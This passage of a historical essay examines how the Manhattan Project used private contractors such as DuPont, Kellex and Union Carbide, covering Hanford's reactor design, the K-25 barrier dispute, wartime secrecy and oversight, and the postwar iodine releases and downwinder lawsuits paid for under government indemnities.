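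Matthias flew to San Francisco to tell Groves, who called Chicago for help and angrily asked why the earlier reactors had not revealed the problem. Compton replied that temperature changes had hidden the effect at Clinton.

The remedy was to load uranium into more channels. On 3 October B was running at 10 to 15 megawatts with up to 1,003 channels loaded. It reached 124 megawatts at the end of November. About 400 channels still had no water fittings, which workers installed during December. B reached 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945, with 2,002 channels loaded.

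These figures suggest that B would have produced about half as much plutonium without the extra channels. At the end of November it was running at half power and almost certainly not using many more than 1,600 channels. A reactor with only 1,500 would probably have produced some plutonium, but much too slowly. DuPont could not easily have added channels later, because running the reactor made its interior too radioactive to work on. In the summer of 1945 Hanford delivered barely enough plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb, so halving the output would have caused a serious delay.

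It was DuPont's engineers who insisted on paying for the margin when nobody could say exactly what it was for, but the physicists deserve some of the credit too. The 1943 memorandum, which DuPont and the university both approved, had warned that by-products might "poison" the reactor and that it needed a reserve of reactivity. Some accounts give part of the credit to John Wheeler, a Chicago physicist assigned to work with DuPont, who had worried about this possibility. Fermi also advised the operators at Hanford during the start-up.

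### The barrier for K-25

K-25 needed a huge area of barrier with uniform microscopic holes. Columbia University was responsible for the research, under the chemist Harold Urey. By 1943 its main candidate was a nickel barrier developed by Edward Norris and Edward Adler. The Army had a factory in Decatur, Illinois, ready to make it, but the barrier was brittle and uneven. Hugh Taylor, a Princeton chemist, said in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Hugh Taylor's Interview* that the work was in a "very bad way" when he joined it.

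Other researchers were trying nickel powder. Lauchlin Currie, a Carbide scientist, told Groueff in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that Foster Nix could make his powder barrier only a few square inches at a time. Clarence Johnson of Kellex combined the two approaches by plating nickel onto the powder. Currie thought Johnson's main contribution was a way to measure the barrier and keep it uniform, which mattered a great deal for mass production.

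Urey opposed switching to the new barrier because he thought the change would make K-25 too late for the war. Percival Keith, the head of Kellex, wanted to switch. A visiting team of British scientists thought that the new barrier would probably turn out better, but that the old one was further along.

Groves had the formal power to decide, and in January 1944 he chose the new barrier. Workers removed the equipment for the old barrier from the Decatur factory. Keith prevailed partly because Groves trusted Kellex to solve the manufacturing problem and had lost confidence in Urey. In another Nuclear Museum interview, Groves recalled that the barrier was always "two weeks more" away, and blamed Urey for failing to organise his laboratory. Groves also said that Keith could not get the information he needed from Columbia and had to do much of the basic research himself.

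Groves and Keith won the dispute with Urey, so their accounts of him call for some caution. James Stowers, the Army officer who oversaw K-25 in New York, told Groueff that Urey's negative attitude had been "good for the project" because it needed a sceptic (Nuclear Museum). Urey was also right that the decision was a gamble, because nobody had yet made the new barrier in quantity and the plant was useless without it.

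Groves had already made the project less dependent on the new barrier. In August 1943, according to Atomic Archive, the Army lowered K-25's target enrichment and decided that the plant would supply Y-12, whose capacity it would double. If the barrier had failed, Y-12 could have continued with unenriched uranium, though more slowly. Parts of K-25 were working by March 1945, so Urey had been too pessimistic about the date.

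In the Nuclear Museum's *Percival Keith's Interview*, Keith gave much of the credit for finishing the plant to another change, the decision to replace flat barriers with tubes. Kellex normally handled engineering questions of this kind.

### Independence, authority or luck?

One explanation for the project's success is that the Army hired capable companies and let them decide how to do the work. The best evidence is the 500 extra channels in each Hanford reactor, which the physicists considered unnecessary and an Army office checking every expense might well have removed. DuPont's choice of water cooling is weaker evidence, since the design came from Wigner, but the company was free to consider the idea on its merits and had no stake in the Met Lab's earlier preference for helium.

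The other explanation is that Groves deserves most of the credit. Robert Norris calls him the project's "indispensable man" in the subtitle of his biography of the general. Groves's first days in command are good evidence for this, because little else about the project changed. In the summer of 1942, Marshall had neither bought the Tennessee site nor obtained a high enough priority for materials. Groves settled both within days of his appointment and secured the right to use AAA, the highest rating. The barrier decision also needed someone with his authority. Kellex could recommend abandoning a new factory's equipment, but Columbia disagreed, and neither could overrule the other.

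His authority also helped the companies. Arthur Squires, an engineer on K-25, recalled that Kellex recruited top people from across the industry "pretty much on a command basis" (Nuclear Museum). An ordinary engineering company could not have done that, however independent it was.

But the project's priority had limits. With an AAA rating, Hanford could get steel but could not keep workers in a desert construction camp. DuPont recruited 94,307 workers for a construction force that peaked at nearly 45,000, which gives some idea of how many left. The Army had to set up a committee to reduce turnover and spend money on recreation. Matthias's prefabricated houses also had to wait for the transport regulators.

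Luck mattered too, mostly in the physics. Fermi's reactor worked with margin to spare, and the xenon problem turned out to be solvable with more uranium. If B Reactor had needed 2,500 channels, the extra ones DuPont built as a precaution would not have been enough. The Army relied less on luck in enriching uranium because it was paying for more than one process. For plutonium, the Army depended on three reactors of nearly identical design after Groves turned down the larger heavy-water programme.

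Later events suggest that contractor independence was not enough by itself. In the 1980s the government knew far more about reactors than DuPont had in 1943, yet it spent most of a decade arguing over the site and design of replacements for its ageing production reactors. It cancelled the effort after the Cold War ended. The government still had contractors, but no official could choose a site in a month without asking Congress or nearby residents, and there was no war to make people accept such a decision.

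Groves's authority would not have been enough either. He could choose between two barriers, but he could not have designed one, and he could not have known that B Reactor would need 2,000 channels. He was most useful when his contractors and scientists disagreed and somebody had to choose quickly. He left DuPont alone on most engineering questions, and at Hanford that restraint probably mattered as much as any order he gave.

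## Secrecy as a condition of the contracts

Groves could settle disputes among his contractors partly because he was one of the few people who knew what all of them were doing. The Manhattan District kept it that way through compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what their own task requires. Under its regulations, people could have classified information only if they needed it for their job, and only as much as the job required. The regulations also directed employers to organise their staff into small teams, "each working on its own phase of the job", and to stop them from inspecting or discussing other teams' work. These rules appear in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history that relies heavily on the Army's account but includes the views of the Army's critics.

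The civilian committee that preceded the OSRD had required strict compartmentalization among its uranium researchers since June 1940, but it dealt mainly with laboratories. The Army extended the rule to factories, drawings and purchase orders.

### How contractors kept the secret

Army regulations made the managers and employees of every firm on classified work responsible for protecting it, so a company that signed a secret contract had to police its own staff. The District's security office advised on how secret each of the District's thousands of contracts should be. The District also barred manufacturers from making and assembling certain equipment in the same place, and required engineers to divide the plants' blueprints so that no one could work out much from a single set. When the plants were ready to start, their managers had to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers,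 which presumably cost more than buying in bulk.

The main contracts themselves disclosed very little. A clerk could handle DuPont's agreement to make "a secret product" without learning what the product was, and the Army kept K-25's output figures in a separate letter.

Some companies also reorganised. The Manhattan District gave "security and accounting reasons" for the creation of Kellex, a Kellogg subsidiary. The two reasons were connected, since Kellogg's ordinary bookkeepers had no need to see the subsidiary's invoices. DuPont created a division called TNX inside its explosives department and staffed it with good people from all over the company. Their old departments were not supposed to know what they had left to do. Carpenter told the journalist Stephane Groueff, in a recorded interview since published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that employees with government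 clearance could not discuss the work with anyone who lacked it. Even people in Wilmington whose families had moved to Hanford did not know what was going on there. When Groueff asked whether other departments knew, Carpenter said that "theoretically they didn't", which suggests that some had guessed.

The District monitored contractors' security from eleven branch intelligence offices. Its inspectors checked how contractors stored documents, and its security staff reviewed their recruiting, their letters and the statements they filed with the stock market regulator. Contractors briefed their employees on security using material from the District, which also supplied payroll inserts and stickers for telephones. Armed guards checked identification at the plants. The project also used code names, such as "Site Y" for Los Alamos and "94" for plutonium, and Arthur Compton travelled as "A. H.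 Comas".

The District also placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants, while other agents watched suspects from outside. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, and another took a job as a bellhop and was promoted to bell captain within months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Atom Bomb Espionage*.

Clearance was less strict than these measures suggest, because Groves put speed first. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Oppenheimer was already running Los Alamos on an interim clearance. In July Groves ordered his full clearance "without delay", regardless of what was in the security files, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Groves later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him.

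Secrecy could also make a contractor unpopular for reasons it could not explain. In the spring of 1943 DuPont was looking for housing for thousands of Hanford workers in towns that already resented the Army for taking land. Rumours spread and local newspapers criticised the company. Matthias and his staff visited local service clubs to defend DuPont, but could not tell them what the company was building.

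### What DuPont's directors knew

Groves told company executives about the project before anyone had investigated them. In his memoir, excerpted by Isegoria, he wrote that there was no time for detailed security checks before negotiations, so he relied on "the discretion and patriotism of American industry". He considered this a good risk and said industry never disappointed him.

Groves also described the DuPont board meeting that approved the contract. As the directors came in, they were asked not to look at the papers lying face down on the table. Carpenter told them that the executive committee recommended taking on a government project in an unexplored field, which would strain the company to the utmost and might, under some conditions, nearly destroy it. He said the highest officials considered the project of great military importance, and that any director who wanted to know its purpose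 could turn over the papers before voting. None did, before or afterwards, though all were heavy stockholders. Groves called this "a true display of real patriotism".

Carpenter could not remember the face-down papers but did not rule them out. He thought Groves had been "a little dramatic" and said DuPont's board did not usually do that sort of thing. There may just have been reports on the table that the directors did not discuss in detail. Groves was not a DuPont director and was probably repeating what someone had told him, so the face-down papers are the least reliable part of the story.

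The two men agreed on the more important facts. About nine members of the executive committee knew what the project was and made the decision. The full board of about thirty heard that the project was important and dangerous, and ratified the decision without further discussion. Carpenter remembered using the word "catastrophic". He also thought that all the directors had clearance and could have learned anything he knew by asking, so in his account the government's rules did not keep the board uninformed. A board of thirty tends to approve what trusted officers recommend, and its action is, in his words, "apt to be rather perfunctory".

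DuPont's stockholders knew less than the directors and had no vote on the contract. The indemnity protected them from most of the financial risk, but they could not have known that. DuPont's leaders were much better informed than the University of California's, who signed the Los Alamos contract without knowing the laboratory's purpose. DuPont could insist on very specific protection because nine of its executives understood what might go wrong.

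### Congress and the money

Competitive bidding would have meant showing the specifications to every bidder. The 1940 act already let the War Department award contracts without it, so secrecy removed a check that had become optional. Congress's control over spending was harder to avoid, because the Army could not spend money that Congress had not approved.

At first the Manhattan District drew on a general Army budget heading, Engineer Service, which worked while its needs were modest. By early 1944 it expected to need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July, about 30 percent of the project's eventual cost, and its leaders decided they had to tell someone in Congress.

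On 18 February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vannevar Bush and Army Chief of Staff General George Marshall briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House leaders of both parties on the project's history, cost and likely military use. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. The seven legislators promised to get the money through committee without disclosing its purpose, and most of their colleagues accepted their word that the money was necessary.

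The seven legislators were a little over 1 percent of Congress, and they heard about the project late. The first briefing came fourteen months after DuPont signed its letter contract, when builders were already at work on both Hanford and K-25. The legislators could have refused more money only by abandoning half-built plants in the middle of a war, so in practice Stimson was asking them to help finish the project.

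Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war contracts. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to look into a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The Spokane Spokesman-Review printed the story the same day, and the wire services picked it up. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary censorship system for the press, had the articles withdrawn before they spread widely.

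Truman did not press the inquiry. Stimson told him that the project was the greatest secret of the war and asked him to call off his investigation, according to *How much did Truman know about the Manhattan project*, an anonymous forum discussion. The discussion is a poor source for Stimson's wording, but historians generally agree that he turned Truman away. Truman learned what the money was for only after he became President in April 1945.

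Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, was more persistent. In late 1943, War Department officials had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge. In February 1945 he told the Under Secretary of War that he had heard rumours of waste and would not approve the next year's funding for the project, now listed under "Expediting Production", without more information. Stimson and another committee member, John Taber, persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit to some of the project's outlying installations.

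Engel eventually got more than that when he, Taber and three other members of the committee spent two days at Oak Ridge in May 1945, guided by Groves and Nichols. They left convinced that the government had spent the money well. By then all three Hanford reactors were running and parts of K-25 were in production, so it was too late to reverse the decisions to build them. Five legislators on a guided tour also could not have found much waste in two days. But Engel had won the visit by threatening to speak in public, which suggests that Congress could have obtained more information earlier if more members had insisted.

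### Auditors and labour boards

The War Department's normal audit rules depended on invoices, payrolls and visits to the factory floor. An auditor could use all three without knowing what a plant made. He could confirm, for example, that a company had bought 500 valves, paid a reasonable price and received them, but not whether the plant needed that many.

A financial audit does not establish whether a plant is worth building, but on an ordinary project other people can raise that question. A rival bidder may offer a cheaper design, or a congressional committee may call an engineer to testify. For the bomb plants, the question was left mainly to the Manhattan District, which had itself approved the design. Outside accountants audited DuPont's overhead, but they were checking how the company had divided its costs, not the case for building Hanford.

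*Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (Truslow, 1973) reports that the founders of Los Alamos made many agreements orally, which no auditor could check afterwards, and that some written records were destroyed to protect the secret.

Secrecy also suspended part of labour law. The National Labor Relations Board normally held public hearings and elections to decide whether a union would represent a group of workers, but the Manhattan District concluded that hearings would reveal classified information. By the summer of 1944 two craft unions had asked to represent workers at K-25, and the Board agreed to leave their petitions undecided. Elsewhere officials persuaded unions to withdraw. In a few cases the District ran the election itself.

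District officers attended union meetings at Oak Ridge and reviewed the unions' correspondence. They handled grievances internally and investigated wage complaints on behalf of the Department of Labor. The District was therefore judging complaints against contractors whose pay scales it approved and whom it depended on to finish quickly. It may have judged them fairly, but workers had no independent body to turn to. Oak Ridge's main plants did not hold union elections until August 1946, a year after the war ended. Carbide's workers chose a union in a run-off that September and had a contract by December. The District still recognised no union at Hanford at the end of 1946.

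### Safety behind the compartments

The best-known example of secrecy endangering workers comes from *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture by Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution. They intended to handle enriched uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and assumed the plant would never have that much in one place.

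But the water in a uranium solution slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a far smaller quantity can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the uranium would not explode like a bomb. The people designing the plant did not know this because it was part of the bomb physics that the Army confined to Los Alamos. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain and told him what to say if the Army objected, which was that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety at the plant unless the staff there understood the danger. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes, and the engineers changed their designs.

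The Manhattan District's history of K-25 supports the technical part of this story. It describes a "special hazard" from the material's ability to fission, and the careful checks engineers had to make of equipment and procedures so that a critical mass, enough to sustain a chain reaction, could never collect. The evidence for the delay is mainly Feynman's account, given thirty years later, and he enjoyed telling stories in which he outwitted officials. Still, the regulations would be expected to cause such a delay. The engineers did not know that slow neutrons mattered, so they had no reason to ask about them, and the physicists who did know were not supposed to discuss the bomb with anyone at a production plant.

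Ordinary workers knew much less than the engineers, and most did not know what their plant made. At Y-12, officials gave the operators a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and said its only purpose was to help them do their jobs. Workers at Baker Brothers, the Toledo machine shop, handled uranium with little idea of its dangers.

DuPont's managers knew enough about Hanford to plan for a disaster. Carpenter recalled that the company had organised cars to get everyone off the site quickly and had agreed evacuation plans with communities up to about 100 miles away. He estimated that about 50,000 people were on the site or nearby. He gave these figures more than twenty years later and joked about his poor memory, so they are rough. The plan may well have protected people if the reactor had failed. But the construction workers could not weigh that risk when they decided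 whether to take the job, while DuPont's executive committee had spent weeks weighing it and had obtained an indemnity.

### Spies and careless talk

The District investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information and corrected more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material. Most of the leaks were accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached that the power of God was greater than the energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A project employee who leaked information usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

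The District found no German or Japanese spies, but the Soviet Union, an ally, did obtain information from the project. By early 1943 employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. In 1944 a senior scientist there gave Soviet officials information about reactors and chemistry. A Soviet agent who was an engineer recruited sources at the Met Lab in Chicago. Counterintelligence officers found these leaks during the war, and the laboratories dismissed the people involved. The Army drafted some of the Berkeley suspects and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them.

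The University of California dismissed Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French literature, after Oppenheimer named him as an intermediary for Soviet espionage. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that he passed on any secrets.

The worst leaks were at Los Alamos, and the District learned of them only after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, gave the Soviet Union much of what he knew about the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, passed on information through his sister and her husband, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, according to prosecutors at the Rosenbergs' trial. Fuchs worked for the British government and Greenglass for the Army, so stricter checks by the University on its own employees would not have caught them.

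Compartmentalization probably did limit what the Berkeley and Chicago spies could steal, since neither laboratory had the whole design. It could do little to limit what Fuchs could steal, because his job required him to know how the bomb worked. Los Alamos needed its scientists to share more than other sites did, and Oppenheimer held regular meetings where they could hear about one another's work. Cutting off that exchange would have made Fuchs less useful to the Soviet Union, but it would also have made it harder for everyone at Los Alamos to work on the bomb.

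### Did secrecy slow the work?

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", but he also defended it as good management. He thought it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity at the government's expense. He added that every member of the project thoroughly understood his own part (Isegoria, *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025).

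The argument for limiting what each worker knew was reasonable for much of the project. A pipefitter at K-25 could do excellent work without knowing about fission, and a chemist at the Met Lab did not need to follow the arguments about K-25's barrier. Scientists could easily have spent months on interesting questions that had nothing to do with a bomb. Keeping staff at each plant from learning about the other plants also gave each contractor a clear task.

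Many of the scientists disagreed. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month and complained that working under the policy was like doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". In December 1942, Compton suggested increasing the number of responsible people exempt from the restrictions. British scientists who arrived that winter thought the rules made efficient work impossible, and soon found that the Americans were using them as an excuse to withhold information from Britain.

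The dispute was partly about agreements such as the one Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer made in June 1943. It allowed the Met Lab and Los Alamos to exchange only information that would "benefit work at both". It named the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. On the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Read strictly, the agreement ruled out sharing information that Los Alamos badly needed if Chicago had no use for it. Even Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the terms might prove too restrictive, and Oppenheimer was soon unhappy with them. People could ask the District or Groves for an exception, but they first had to know that useful information existed.

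Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Met Lab, made the most serious charge against compartmentalization. He told a congressional committee after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier. He said scientists had not put two and two together and seen that they could produce enough uranium-235, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". If he was right, the delay probably came before Groves took over. The Military Policy Committee approved full-scale plants in November 1942, and eighteen months before that a civilian committee with its own compartmentalization rules ran the uranium work. His complaint is therefore better evidence against secrecy in early research than against the way Groves ran the factories. Nobody can test the eighteen-month figure, since the early programme also lacked money and urgency.

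James Franck, another Met Lab scientist, took a more balanced view in September 1945. He admitted that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said that the project had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Secrecy probably did the least harm in construction, where tasks were easy to separate, and the most where one group's physics affected another group's safety. Groves's rule was that people should have everything they needed for their jobs. But the Army did not know enough physics to tell what the engineers at Oak Ridge needed, and only a visitor from another compartment noticed what they lacked.

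## What happened to the contracts and the liabilities after the war

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan District's plants and contracts at the start of 1947. Union Carbide and the University of California were still working under their contracts. DuPont had left Hanford four months earlier, but it had returned to plutonium work by 1950.

### DuPont, Carbide and the University after 1945

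General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford on 1 September 1946. Like DuPont, it agreed to earn no profit, according to *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (9th Cir. 2008), a federal appeals court ruling on lawsuits that Hanford's neighbours later brought. But GE gained more from the arrangement than DuPont had. By January 1951 its contract also covered the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in Schenectady, New York, GE's home town, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's ninth semiannual report to Congress (1951). A government-funded reactor laboratory there was valuable to a company that hoped to sell reactors.

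In January 1950 President Truman directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The AEC wanted more reactors and asked DuPont to design, build and run them. DuPont accepted the same terms as at Hanford, including the one-dollar fee. Crawford Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, wrote to the company's 122,000 stockholders that it had not wanted the job. TIME reported that it had agreed only "upon assurances from highest governmental sources" that the project was vital. In the letter he described the project only as "new production facilities for atomic materials".

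The AEC spent four months considering more than 100 sites, and on 28 November 1950 announced that it had chosen 200,000 acres in South Carolina. DuPont ran the Savannah River Plant there until 1989. The columnist Arthur Krock pointed out that the government was relying on DuPont's size while suing to break the company up. The wartime contract had increased this dependence by giving DuPont experience that almost no other company had.

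Carbide's role grew faster. It took over Y-12 from Tennessee Eastman in 1947 and the former Clinton Laboratories in 1948. In December 1950 the AEC announced that Carbide would run a second gaseous diffusion plant near Paducah, Kentucky. Carbide would also design the process and buy the special equipment, work that Kellex had done at K-25.

The University of California had taken on Los Alamos as a wartime duty, and its officers considered giving up the contract after the war but renewed it. By 1951 the AEC had relieved the University of some of the burden by hiring the Zia Company to run the town and service the laboratory, and by handling construction itself. Seidel notes that in 1952 the University also became the operator of a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, California. The University remained the sole operator of Los Alamos until 2006, when a partnership that included it took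 over.

### Why the Atomic Energy Commission kept the contractors

The law that created the AEC let it run the plants with its own employees or through contractors. The commissioners chose contractors, and in a 1951 report they called this "probably" their most important administrative decision. One of the five who signed the report was Henry Smyth, who had written the government's 1945 account of the bomb project.

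Their first reason was continuity. The contractors were running the plants well in 1947, and replacing them with government employees might have reduced or stopped production. This was a good reason in 1947, but an agency that inherits working contractors can give it in any year. The AEC said it had since considered direct government operation for several new projects and had found each time that an experienced company would be faster and more efficient, but it did not publish those comparisons.

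The commissioners also had a political reason for using contractors. The government had a legal monopoly on making bomb material, and the Senate committee that drafted the law wanted to reconcile that monopoly with private enterprise. Contracts let companies learn about atomic energy while it was still secret, so that they could compete when the monopoly ended. But companies inside the programme learned things their rivals could not, so the AEC tried to bring in more firms and publish what it safely could.

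The main production contracts changed little. One still contained a clause from the Manhattan District that made all work subject to the contracting officer's approval. The clause allowed the AEC to supervise a contractor closely or leave it largely alone. Universities that ran the laboratories generally received no fee. For companies running production plants, the AEC covered head-office costs through an overhead allowance, a special fund or part of a fee. It also indemnified its contractors "in varying degrees according to other arrangements for payment", which suggests that it still treated the fee and the indemnity as parts of one bargain, as DuPont had.

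A local board of at least three officials chose the firms for new construction on cost-plus-fixed-fee terms. On one project the board may have started with brochures from as many as 140 companies. It narrowed the list, visited the remaining firms' offices to check their staff, finances and past work, and then negotiated. The AEC used competitive bids where it could write full specifications in advance.

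The AEC also stopped using cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for work that had become routine. Companies that prepared uranium for the plants had mostly worked on those terms during the war. By 1951 they received a fixed price per unit, which the AEC usually renegotiated every quarter after inspecting their books. In auditing, contractors, AEC staff and the General Accounting Office had all been checking the same vouchers one by one. The AEC replaced this with commercial-style accounts, in which it treated each large contractor as a branch office.

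In the 1960s James Ramey, then an AEC commissioner, defended the system in *Economy in Government Contracting*. Only about 7,000 of the more than 135,000 people in the programme worked for the AEC. Ramey said the AEC was responsible for "what" to do and the contractor for "how" to do it. He conceded that a fixed fee gave a company no profit motive to cut costs, but thought rivalry between contractors could help, since by then DuPont and GE both made plutonium, and Goodyear and Carbide both enriched uranium. He also argued that a contractor with nothing to gain from lower costs had no reason to skimp on safety.

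That argument is sound as far as money goes. At Hanford, however, the pressure on safety came from the government's demand for plutonium.

### The iodine releases

The uranium slugs from Hanford's reactors contained iodine-131, a radioactive by-product of fission. When workers dissolved the slugs to extract the plutonium, some of the iodine escaped into the air and settled on pastures. Cows ate the grass, and people drank the milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and children were at particular risk.

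The simplest way to reduce the releases was to store the slugs longer before dissolving them. Half of any iodine-131 decays in about eight days, so an extra 40 days would have removed about 97 percent of what was left. The Met Lab had set a thyroid limit of one rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a day for people continuously exposed, and had approved procedures meant to keep releases within it. But longer storage often conflicted with the government's orders for more plutonium.

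Cooling the fuel for an extra 40 days in the summer of 1945 would have prevented the United States from having a plutonium bomb before Japan surrendered. There was less reason to hurry after the war. With enough storage space, longer cooling would have delayed deliveries once without reducing Hanford's annual plutonium output. GE asked for longer cooling times, and the AEC refused.

A later government study estimated that 88 percent of Hanford's iodine emissions occurred between 1944 and 1946, and DuPont ran the plant for most of that period. Better equipment had reduced the emissions by the 1950s. The neighbours did not know about any of this until the government declassified records in 1986, according to Fox News (2015). The study's first estimates of radiation doses were published in 1990, and thousands of people sued DuPont, GE and later contractors.

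### Could the contractors claim immunity?

The plaintiffs sued under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents. Under the act, federal courts hear such claims and apply the law of the state concerned, and the government indemnifies its nuclear contractors. Congress passed the act to encourage companies to do nuclear work and to make sure that victims could collect damages.

The companies' broadest argument was the government contractor defence. In June 1988 the Supreme Court had held that a contractor that follows the government's specifications can share the government's immunity. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the defence could cover running a plant as well as designing equipment, but rejected it at Hanford for two reasons. Congress had amended the Price-Anderson Act less than two months after the Supreme Court's decision, so the judges did not think Congress had written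 the law with a settled defence in mind. They also thought immunity would defeat the purpose of the act, since the government had promised to pay the contractors' liabilities so that victims could be compensated.

The first reason depends on a coincidence of dates, and Congress may well have known about the defence, because some courts had accepted versions of it since the 1960s. The second reason is much stronger, because an indemnity has almost nothing to pay for if the company also has immunity. The promise that had protected DuPont from loss therefore helped its neighbours sue the company.

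The companies also argued that they had kept to the Met Lab's limits. The court accepted that federal safety standards could protect a company from liability, but found that no such standards existed in the 1940s. It regarded the Met Lab's limits as internal rules without the force of law.

Under Washington State law, a company must pay for the harm caused by its "abnormally dangerous" activities even if it was careful. DuPont and GE said they had not known the risks of radioactive iodine at the time. The judges replied that the companies should have expected harm of that general kind, and pointed out that the government had agreed to limit their liability because of such risks. DuPont's insistence in 1943 on describing Hanford's dangers in writing now counted against it.

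DuPont and GE's last argument was that they had been performing a public service. The law makes an exception for those carrying out a public duty, such as public employees, or railways that must accept dangerous freight. The companies said the patriotic circumstances put them in a similar position. The court called this a close question but ruled against them because neither company had been legally obliged to run Hanford. DuPont had at first refused the job, which showed that it was free to do so.

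A federal court in Kentucky had reached the opposite result in a 1993 case about another nuclear plant, under that state's broader version of the exception. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the government had relied on the contractors' expertise and lacked the ability to control nuclear plants. The court's own account of the facts weakens that argument, because it includes the AEC's refusal of GE's request for longer cooling, which was the safer course. That decision mattered most to the neighbours. The court's argument that the companies had been free to turn the contract down was stronger.

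The companies appealed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Spokane weekly Inlander reported.

### The trial and the settlements

Each plaintiff had to prove that the releases had caused their illness, but not that DuPont or GE had been careless. The studies presented at trial had firmly linked thyroid disease only to doses of at least 100 rads, though some researchers thought 40 might be enough. None of the plaintiffs at the trial had received more than 100 rads, and many had received less than 40, so their experts had to extrapolate from higher doses.

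The two sides chose twelve test cases to help them settle the rest. Six ended before trial. In 2005 a jury awarded $227,508 and $317,251 to two people with thyroid cancer, and decided against three people with underactive thyroids. It could not agree on the claim of Shannon Rhodes, who had drunk milk from her family's cows in the 1940s and whose cancer had spread to her lungs. She lost at a second trial that November. The Ninth Circuit later ordered new trials for the three people with underactive thyroids because the judge had made mistakes in handling expert evidence. It also ruled that people without symptoms could not recover the cost of medical check-ups.

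The scientific evidence remained in dispute. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) spent more than $20 million on a 1999 study that found no increase in thyroid disease among people who had been children downwind of Hanford, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing*. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, a lawyer for the plaintiffs said that government-funded studies had grossly underestimated the children's doses. The CDC study is good evidence against a large rise in disease across the area, but weaker evidence about any one person who drank a lot of contaminated milk.

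Lawyers for the contractors counted as many as 5,000 claimants at the peak, and the plaintiffs' side counted about 3,550, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. An early settlement offer that became public was $150,000 for thyroid cancer, $40,000 for an underactive thyroid and $10,000 for thyroid nodules, but only for people above certain doses. According to Law360's *In Re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation*, the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's weapons plants, agreed in July 2011 to pay nearly $800,000 to 139 plaintiffs, an average of less than $5,800 each. The last large group settled confidentially in the autumn of 2015, about 70 years after the worst releases.

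### Who paid

The companies did not pay for the verdicts or the lawyers. According to the Department of Energy's *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE* (2008), the department had to reimburse them for their legal costs and any liability. It was not a party to the case but had a contractual right to direct the defence. DuPont had obtained much the same terms in 1943.

Estimates of the legal bill vary. The Seattle Times' *Hanford Legal Fees* (1992) put the cost of the first three years at $39 million. Steele and Lynch, in *Hanford*, a newspaper investigation published about two years later, counted $29.6 million in payments to the contractors' lawyers since 1991, plus $5.82 million for databases. The Seattle Times figure may have included money the government had budgeted but not yet spent. By May 2005 the defence had cost more than $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times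 (2005). That is about 110 times what the jury awarded. Two other estimates are higher. An interviewee in the Nuclear Museum's *Hanford Downwinders’ Struggle for Justice* put the cost at $80 million, and Fox News gave $100 million in its report on Rhodes's second trial.

Some of this was waste. At first twelve law firms worked on the defence, and one assigned 44 lawyers to it. Another charged $1.75 a page for faxes, half of which went between its own offices. In the early 1990s the Energy Department had no standard for acceptable legal costs, and its local office approved almost every bill. After a congressional inquiry in 1994, the department reduced the number of firms to two and put DuPont in charge of the defence.

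The bills became much smaller. Invoices in the Department of Energy's *Freedom of Information Act Request (FOI 2010-01591)* (2010) show that DuPont's lawyers and consultants cost about $775,000 in the 2009 financial year. That was still almost as much as the 139 plaintiffs received in the 2011 settlement.

The indemnity gave the companies little financial reason to settle. An ordinary defendant compares the cost of settling with the cost of continuing to fight, but DuPont and GE could pass both costs on to the government. The government therefore had a reason to limit the total. Fighting may have saved it money, since both sides thought before the 2005 verdict that damages could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. But $60 million divided among 3,550 claimants would have come to about $17,000 each, roughly three times the average in the 2011 settlement.

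The indemnity brought DuPont into the project, as the Army needed in 1942. It was also fair for the government to carry much of the risk, because the government set the production targets and, in GE's case, refused the safer procedure. But the companies were still responsible for running the plant, and their stockholders paid nothing for the harm it caused.

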